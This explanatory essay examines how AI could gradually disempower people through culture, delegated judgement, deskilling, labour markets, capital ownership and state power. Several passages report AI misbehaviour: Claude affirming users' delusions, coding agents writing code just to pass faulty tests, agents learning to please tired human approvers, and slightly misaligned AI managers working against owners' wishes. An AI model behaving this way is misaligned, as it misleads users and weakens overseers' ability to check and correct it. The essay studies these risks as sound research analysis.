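Deezer tells listeners which tracks are AI-generated and also limits what they hear. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026), it has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the company credits its own measures for AI music's small share of streams, so the share could be higher on a service that recommended AI tracks freely. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports that 43% of people who switch to Deezer already have AI tracks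 in their playlists, although a single track would be enough to count. Deezer's figures therefore show that a large supply of AI-made work need not win an audience when a platform resists it, but they don't show how much of it listeners would accept if no platform did.

Kulveit and colleagues reply to the objection that culture forms people's preferences as well as satisfying them. For example, the modern Western view that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. If AI systems produced most of what people grew up reading and watching, they would help form the tastes that are supposed to keep them in check. Evidence from Deezer's listeners can't settle this, because most of them formed their tastes on human music. Persuasion experiments show that AI can change people's opinions on a policy, but that is a much smaller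 change than altering what they want out of life.

Some human wants are also hard to remove. Culture can lead individuals to starve themselves or die for a cause, but most people in any society still want to live, avoid pain and see their children do well. People would resist ideas that plainly threaten these wants, so drift is more likely where the harm is slow or where people disagree about whether it is harm. AI also makes appealing films and songs cheap to produce, so people who opposed a harmful trend could make work as engaging as their opponents', even with far less money.

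The AI systems that produce culture have owners. If a few companies or governments decided what those systems made and recommended, they would shape public taste for their own purposes. Power would be concentrated in their hands, and most other people would gradually lose control over culture. Culture would be outside everyone's control only if the owners lost control too, perhaps because competition forced them to supply whatever spread best, or because their own tastes had changed along with everybody else's.

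The argument from human demand also depends on people having money to spend. People who live on wages can pay for the culture they like and let the rest fail. If most of that income disappeared, creators and platforms would have more reason to serve whoever or whatever could still pay.

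## How individuals hand over judgement and lose skill

Money gives people influence over culture and the economy only if they decide for themselves what is worth paying for. Someone who asks an AI assistant whom to trust, what to say and whether to end a relationship could keep their income and still lose much of their control over their own life. People may also lose the skills they need to notice an AI system's mistakes.

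### Judgement handed over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* measures how often assistants might disempower their users, based on 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper divides situational disempowerment into three kinds and illustrates them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

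| Kind | In the forest example | Severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The person comes to believe the forest is degraded scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The AI pressures them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | None found |
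| Action distortion | The AI drafts a public comment that misstates their position | The user leaves many decisions, in many areas of life, to the AI | 0.018% |

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compared it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

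Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "severe" rating counts as agreement even if the human chose "moderate".

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in at least one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers then assume a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the same rate, 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. The assumed volume is a round number, not Claude's actual traffic, and other assistants may have quite different rates.

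The researchers consider their figures for actual disempowerment a lower bound, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the rating method could also produce false positives. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the cases counted as severe reality distortion.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

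In the reality distortion cases, a user typically suggested a belief, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its agreement. Claude seldom invented anything itself. In other conversations, people asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its judgement, or sent romantic messages that Claude had written word for word. Some later wrote, "it wasn't me".

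The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and personal vulnerability. The more severe each factor was, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. People in a crisis may rely on Claude more, but Opus may also have judged the same advice more harshly when the user was upset.

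### What users approve of

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. The sharpest rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and the people leaving feedback may have changed too. As models made fewer obvious mistakes, for instance, complaints about those mistakes would have become a smaller part of the sample.

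Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval was also above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, and many of those conversations contained expressions of regret. Users who still hold a false belief can't penalise the assistant for it the way they can for advice they regret.

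This matters for post-training, where developers often use a preference model to predict which answer people would prefer. If Anthropic's preference model favoured disempowering answers, training would produce more of them. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from made little difference to how often it chose a disempowering one, so it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Anthropic had trained it to favour answers that were honest and harmless as well as helpful, so a developer that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings might get a worse result.

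### Harmless and harmful delegation

Losing a skill does not always disempower people. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want because they have GPS. The loss disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

It also matters whether people can check the result. A driver soon finds out whether GPS led them to the right address, but someone who leaves a partner because Claude called the partner manipulative may never learn whether that was true.

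AI advice often lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can use AI to learn what an eviction notice means and write a reply. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study in which AI assistance helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems, and notes that less experienced workers usually benefit most. When Jack Clark asked Claude for questions about his conflict with a colleague, he still had to answer them himself.

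Users may also approve of flagged conversations partly because they reasonably want a straight answer. The Claude study doesn't measure how often assistants empower people, or what its users would have done otherwise. Some would have asked a friend who was just as sure their partner was to blame. The study therefore can't show whether assistants reduce people's agency on balance, only that a small share of conversations carry a serious risk of doing so.

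### Doctors working without AI again

Colonoscopy offers a good test of whether experts lose skill, because doctors who use AI to spot growths in the bowel sometimes have to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The Hospitalist reports that all of them had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

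The study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. But chance alone would tend to produce the same pattern, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

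A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors after they used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant, but neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

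The trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

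Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That evidence justifies further testing, but not the claim that AI generally makes expert doctors worse.

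### Programmers and students

Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, either with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest for finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

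Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored well anyway.

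Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5, and removed that access without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. But they had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

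A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The AI group still skipped more problems, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints, although both had done about equally well on the earlier test. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so some people may have stopped trying once they could no longer use the AI.

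Another experiment found that AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most had used AI to explain things, and the group as a whole spent a smaller share of its time writing and a larger share reading. The few who had mostly used AI to write the essay did better only while they had access to it.

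The two results are compatible. Both groups of undergraduates studied for about the same time, so AI changed how they used that time. In the fraction experiments, AI could replace the practice itself. A November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies with strong causal evidence among 1,686 papers on AI in education. It concludes that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. No one yet knows whether any gains last beyond a few weeks.

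People who already have a skill may find it easier to keep learning with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting tool helped senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, do better work later without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among those who had reached elite contests. This is only a correlation, and programmers who were already struggling may have used AI more.

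Teachers and employers can easily miss a loss of skill because they mostly see work people did with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic puzzle experiment, found that people performed better with AI than they did on their own afterwards.

### When human approval becomes empty

Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person to approve what it does. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this person can end up clicking "yes" without judging anything.

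People hand over judgement partly because AI agents produce plans, commands and files faster than anyone can read them. If an agent asks a programmer to approve 300 actions in a day, spending two minutes on each would take ten hours. The programmer can either skim the requests or make the agent wait, which removes much of the reason for using it.

Habit makes skimming more likely. If one action in 500 is harmful, a person who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time, and checking will almost always seem to have been unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is risky, since many of the agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code just to pass a faulty test.

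Reviewers also get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. People take over from the machine only in rare and difficult cases, and routine automation leaves them badly prepared for those cases. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. Their evidence includes programmers' own accounts and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, though this may only mean that the task took less effort. The learning experiments are better evidence, but they tested people for hours or days, not professional reviewers over months.

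Approval without careful review could also affect training. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, agents will learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and the high ratings for flagged Claude conversations make it more plausible.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses.

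People can stay in control without approving every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that step-by-step approval becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. This works only if the people deciding can still recognise a bad plan.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers can still spot an agent's mistakes by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If reviewers miss too many, they need either more time for each decision or regular practice without AI. Both cost money, and a company whose competitors have stopped checking carefully will be under pressure to do the same.

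## How people could lose influence over the economy

Paid work gives people influence over the economy in two ways. Companies that need workers have to offer pay and conditions those workers will accept. The workers then spend their wages, and what they buy determines what companies can profitably make.

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it was 53.0% in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series excludes government, non-profit organisations and households, so it isn't directly comparable with Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% for the whole economy. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation.

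AI probably explains little of the long decline in workers' share of income, which began before many companies used AI. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports an International Labour Organization estimate that productivity had already grown about five percentage points more than labour income worldwide.

### Why companies would replace workers

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could push the labour share much lower. The most obvious is competition. If one delivery company cuts costs by letting AI plan routes and set prices, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same with investment decisions and choosing suppliers, where a company that insisted on close human supervision might be too slow to survive.

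Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies and found early signs that AI is reducing the need for workers. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Six startups built around AI estimated that they would otherwise need four times as many employees on average. But only two companies had automated a whole job and dismissed the person doing it, while ten had hired people because of AI. All 58 were Anthropic customers and the economists didn't choose them at random, so these proportions may not hold for other companies.

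AI labour is also easy to copy. An accountant needs years of training and can serve a limited number of clients, but a company can run another copy of an AI accountant for the cost of the computing. Contractors seem to be affected first. Nine of the companies had cut back on them, and one financial firm had let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Companies had outsourced this work because it was easy to describe precisely, which also makes it easy to give to AI.

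AI is even cheaper for employers because it is taxed and regulated less than human labor. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 for a worker who earns $60,000, and must follow minimum wage and workplace safety laws. They have no equivalent obligations for an AI system that does the same work. Governments have begun to regulate AI, but rules like China's controls on chatbot output do little to narrow this cost gap.

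Finally, people may stop learning and teaching skills they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks AI will do most legal research in ten years has less reason to spend years learning to do it, and a law firm has less reason to teach it. If enough students and firms act on this expectation, skilled researchers become scarce and firms have to buy AI even if it is worse than everyone expected.

Automation is still difficult despite these pressures. Qubit reports that projects ordered by senior managers often stall because they need the help of experts, who don't want to build their own replacements. Much of the AI software that companies bought was also out of date within months.

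### Jobs and pay so far

The clearest change in the labour market is that companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the gap had grown to 19%, according to a revised version of the paper.

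The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest, so about half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no effect on base pay and no widespread job losses. They describe the results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI.

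Evidence on how AI affects recent graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. It attributed part of the earnings loss to moves into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer they studied, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both findings could be right, because a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed.

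South Korea shows a similar split between generations. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that the country had 285,000 fewer workers under 30 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the drop. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. South Korea's shrinking young population would have caused some of the fall anyway, but it doesn't explain why older workers gained jobs in those industries.

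Studies that follow companies mostly find small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of Danish workers to government records and found no detectable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects above 2%. One likely reason is that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job.

Denmark's central bank has found that companies that adopt AI go on to hire fewer people, especially young and highly educated people, than similar companies that don't. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports no clear effect on wages or total employment, which suggests that the people these companies would have hired found work elsewhere. Denmark is a good place to look for early effects because 41% of its companies use AI, double the EU average (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, *Prompting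 Change*, 2026). In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment at companies using AI intensively was similar to other companies'.

Some companies that use AI heavily may even be growing faster. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, surveyed 5,000 European companies in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports no significant overall difference in job creation between companies that used AI and those that didn't, but companies that used it intensively were about 4% more likely to hire. Companies that are already expanding may be more eager to try AI, so this difference doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

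Results also depend on which occupations and years are compared. Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total US employment grew 0.8%. Customer service representatives lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) scored 480 occupations and found that men's employment had grown faster in the more exposed ones since 2017–19, while women's growth barely varied with exposure. Pew's comparison includes several years of growth before ChatGPT existed, which could hide a recent decline.

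Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that some companies are hiring fewer young people, and weak evidence that workers as a whole have lost income because of AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires a much larger change, in which most human work loses its value and displaced workers can't find comparable jobs.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Even if AI's effects on the economy are small now, they could be large later. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model in which automation first raises wages and then sharply reduces them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.

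In the model, the economy needs many small tasks of varying complexity. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The model counts machines as capital, along with buildings and equipment. The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one is of little use if another remains undone.

Automation has two opposite effects on wages. When machines take over a task, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, and their work becomes more valuable because the economy can produce more of everything else. But people also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of an additional hour of their work. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second eventually outweighs it.

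Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. With moderately strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and productivity set to 1, as long as labour is scarce, output and the wage are:

*Y* = 1 / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*]  and  *w* = *Y*²(1 − Φ)²/*L*²

The table applies these formulas to an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour.

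| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. They then fall by nearly 80%, even though people are still needed for almost a tenth of tasks. With stronger complementarity, wages rise for longer and fall more suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages drop by 85% after automation passes about 83% of tasks.

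The collapse is complete once Φ reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), which is 10/11 in this example. At that point, so few tasks require people that some workers have to do jobs machines could also do, and nobody will pay them more than the machine costs. Workers who do the remaining human-only tasks earn no more, because the other workers would compete for any better-paid job.

The table holds capital fixed, but high profits would encourage people to build more machines. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold would rise to 99%. Whether wages collapse therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

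Korinek and Suh model a scenario in which some tasks always remain beyond machines, though fewer every year. In their calibration, capital can grow 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks faster than that, wages collapse. If it shrinks by 9% to 18% a year, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9%, faster automation raises wage growth. For example, a decline of 1% a year gives wage growth of about 2%. No economy has sustained growth anywhere near 18% a year, and if investment were slower than the model assumes, a slower rate of automation could be enough to make wages collapse.

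If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people invest. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse but leaves many hard tasks unautomated, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

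In the simulation, if a tenth of output depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages collapse after about 25 years even if automation is slow. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, could keep wages growing even after machines had learned to do those jobs.

The model's most important omission regarding people's influence is unequal ownership. In the model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it loses nothing overall when income shifts from wages to profits. Most real households own little capital and would lose a great deal from this shift.

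### Who would receive the income

Ordinary people's share of all income has two parts:

share = (labour share × their part of wages) + (capital share × their part of capital income)

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary people (everyone except a wealthy minority) receive 60% of wages and 30% of capital income. If the labour share is 60%, they receive 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 48% of all income. If the labour share falls to 5%, they receive 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 31.5%, and the wealthy minority's share rises from 52% to 68.5%.

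Ordinary people could still become richer. If the economy grew tenfold in the meantime, their total income would be about 6.6 times as high, although their share of its output would be smaller. This is relative disempowerment for them and a gain in power for the wealthy, while humanity as a whole still receives all the income.

Their 30% of capital income might not last, either. The economist Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove a force that has kept inequality in check. When the rich build more factories, the factories need workers, so wages rise and the return on each additional factory falls. If robots could staff the factories, the rich could keep investing without driving up wages, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

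Trammell estimates how unequal incomes would be if all income came from capital. The estimate uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and 1 if one person receives everything. The coefficient is currently 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone earned the same return on their capital, incomes would become as unequal as wealth.

Returns on capital would probably differ from person to person, because people own different kinds. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes little to an automated economy. Shareholders would benefit far more, but 42% of Americans own no shares. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares, while the highest recorded for income in any country is 0.63.

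Many of the best investments are also closed to ordinary savers. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when usually only founders, employees and large investors can own a stake. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. AI might make it easier to pool small savings and invest them in such companies, but Trammell doubts this would close the gap completely.

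If ordinary people's share of capital income fell from 30% to 10%, their share of all income in the example would be 12.5%. Differences between countries could also last, because poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to give underemployed workers better equipment.

These conclusions depend on full automation, no strong redistribution, and some people saving more or earning higher returns than everyone else for a long time. None of the conclusions requires an AI system to own anything. If a few families owned every robot, power would be concentrated, but those families would still have a great deal of influence over the economy.

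### Whether people would keep the capital

Humanity as a whole would lose its economic influence only if AI systems owned capital or made the important decisions about how to use it. If AI systems owned half the capital in the example with a labour share of 5%, humanity's total share of income would fall to 52.5%, and ordinary people's share to about 17%.

The loss of wages alone wouldn't cause people to lose influence over the economy. An AI system can't currently own property in its own name, so the income from its work goes to whoever owns or rents it. Companies have no obvious competitive reason to change that, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems could legally earn wages, people could make so many copies that competition would drive those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems. People who came to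 sympathise with AI systems might give them property rights anyway, but that would be a political choice.

The AI researcher Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning today's capital would not protect people for long. Beren's example is European aristocrats, who owned most of the land and controlled governments when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, often without a revolution. Factories and railways became more profitable than farmland, and much of the profit went to newcomers who had started with a small loan and reinvested what they earned.

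Beren expects owners to have the same difficulty with AI. They can't buy a share in every new company, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. They also can't set a price for capital that captures all the value AI systems create with it, because they won't know how much that is. If 1% of the value went to AI systems in each round of investment, the original owners' share would halve after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents have usually kept less than half in each round, which would reduce their share to below an eighth after three rounds.

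The comparison with the aristocracy has a serious weakness, because the aristocrats lost out to other people, industrialists who could legally own factories and leave them to their children. If an AI system founded a company, the profits would go to the system's owner. Trammell expects automation to make wealth more hereditary, since the entrepreneurs would be property that people could pass on. Beren's argument holds for today's owners, but it applies to humanity as a whole only if AI systems can keep what they earn.

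Beren's other argument is that people could lose effective control of companies long before they lost legal ownership. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and have little reason to study one company closely if they own shares in hundreds. That gap in knowledge would widen if AI managers made thousands of decisions an hour in industries that no human understood.

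Owners could use their own AI systems to watch the managers. If these systems reliably did what the owners intended, leaving the details to them would be like hiring a good fund manager, and the owners would keep their influence. The danger would be greater if the systems were slightly misaligned, for example if they kept expanding the business when the owners would prefer to spend the profits. Owners might not notice for years if the value of their shares kept rising.

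Even with well-aligned AI, less of the economy might serve people's immediate wants. With the parameters in Korinek and Suh's model, the household in a fully automated economy eventually consumes 44% of output and invests the other 56%, whereas consumer spending is about 70% of US output today. The household chooses to invest this much because the returns are so high. Most production could therefore come to consist of machines building more machines, even while people still owned everything.

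Beren thinks the transition would take decades or even centuries and expects most people to live better during it than they do now. This forecast assumes peace, but independent AI systems would have a reason to fight if people tried to confiscate everything they produced. Governments have also seized property from human owners many times. Shares in a robot factory give their owners a claim on it only if courts and police are willing to enforce that claim, even for people whose work the state no longer needs.

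## How states could stop depending on their citizens

Governments have protected people's property and rights partly because they needed those people. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues draw on, argued that states became more responsive as they relied more on their populations for taxes, labour and military service. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this also helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan, which invested heavily in education under autocratic rule, became democracies within about two generations.

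A modern state still depends on its citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who write and apply its laws. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence.

### Taxes, force and law

A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a long-term interest in keeping them healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI did most of the work, much of the government's revenue would come from the companies that owned the AI, and better schools would add little to the budget. People would also lose a way to pressure the government. A general strike puts at least half the budget at risk when taxes on wages supply half the revenue, but a government that got only 5% from those taxes could wait the strikers out.

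Soldiers and police restrain a government because they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it badly mistreats the groups they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march, and the government fell within weeks. Autonomous weapons would lack the family ties that can make soldiers unwilling to attack a crowd. AI surveillance could help a government find organisers before a protest grew, which would weaken the threat of revolt that even dictators have had to take seriously.

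Civil servants can also restrain a leader. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) points out that a president's orders have always passed through people who could question or delay them. AI agents that simply carried out instructions would let a leader wield the bureaucracy and the army "like an exoskeleton". Developers could train agents to refuse some orders, as Anthropic says it does with Claude, but an agent that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one.

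The law depends on human judgement too. A benefits officer can see that a form arrived late because the applicant was in hospital, and a court can make the officer explain a decision under oath. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that an AI system's decisions are much harder to challenge. Its written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, it may make millions of decisions, and trade secrecy may keep investigators from examining it. Someone who lost their benefits could receive a fluent explanation and still have no way to find out the real reason.

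States have strong incentives to automate their work. Kulveit and colleagues mention competition with other countries, lower costs, and AI officials that don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Citizens may add to the pressure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect AI to let people send agencies huge numbers of plausible comments, appeals and records requests. An agency that receives more than its staff can read may need AI to sort them.

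Automation could also benefit citizens. Lazar and Cuéllar think a more capable bureaucracy could be better at doing what voters want and catching officials who enrich themselves.

It is uncertain how much protection citizens would lose if the state needed them less. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a democracy. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet elected governments are careful not to anger them over pensions. These cases show that votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But volunteer soldiers can still refuse orders, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. No country has yet reached the point where the state needs almost none of its citizens.

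### How far governments have gone

In the best-known examples of governments using AI in lawmaking and court rulings, a person still made the final decision. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The same year a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, although he remained responsible for it. US agencies buy enough language models that the government has written a standard contract clause for them.

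AI surveillance is more advanced than autonomous weapons. Lazar and Cuéllar note that governments already use AI to watch populations and to prevent or punish unwanted behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research suggesting that such systems let governments suppress dissent more cheaply and precisely than older methods. In March 2026, they described autonomous weapons as still largely in development. A government can therefore already watch its citizens with relatively few staff, but it still needs people to arrest them.

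Governments that automate with commercial models can also take on the developer's values. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that somebody is coercing it, but a developer whose model works exactly as intended can influence a ministry's decisions without threatening anyone.

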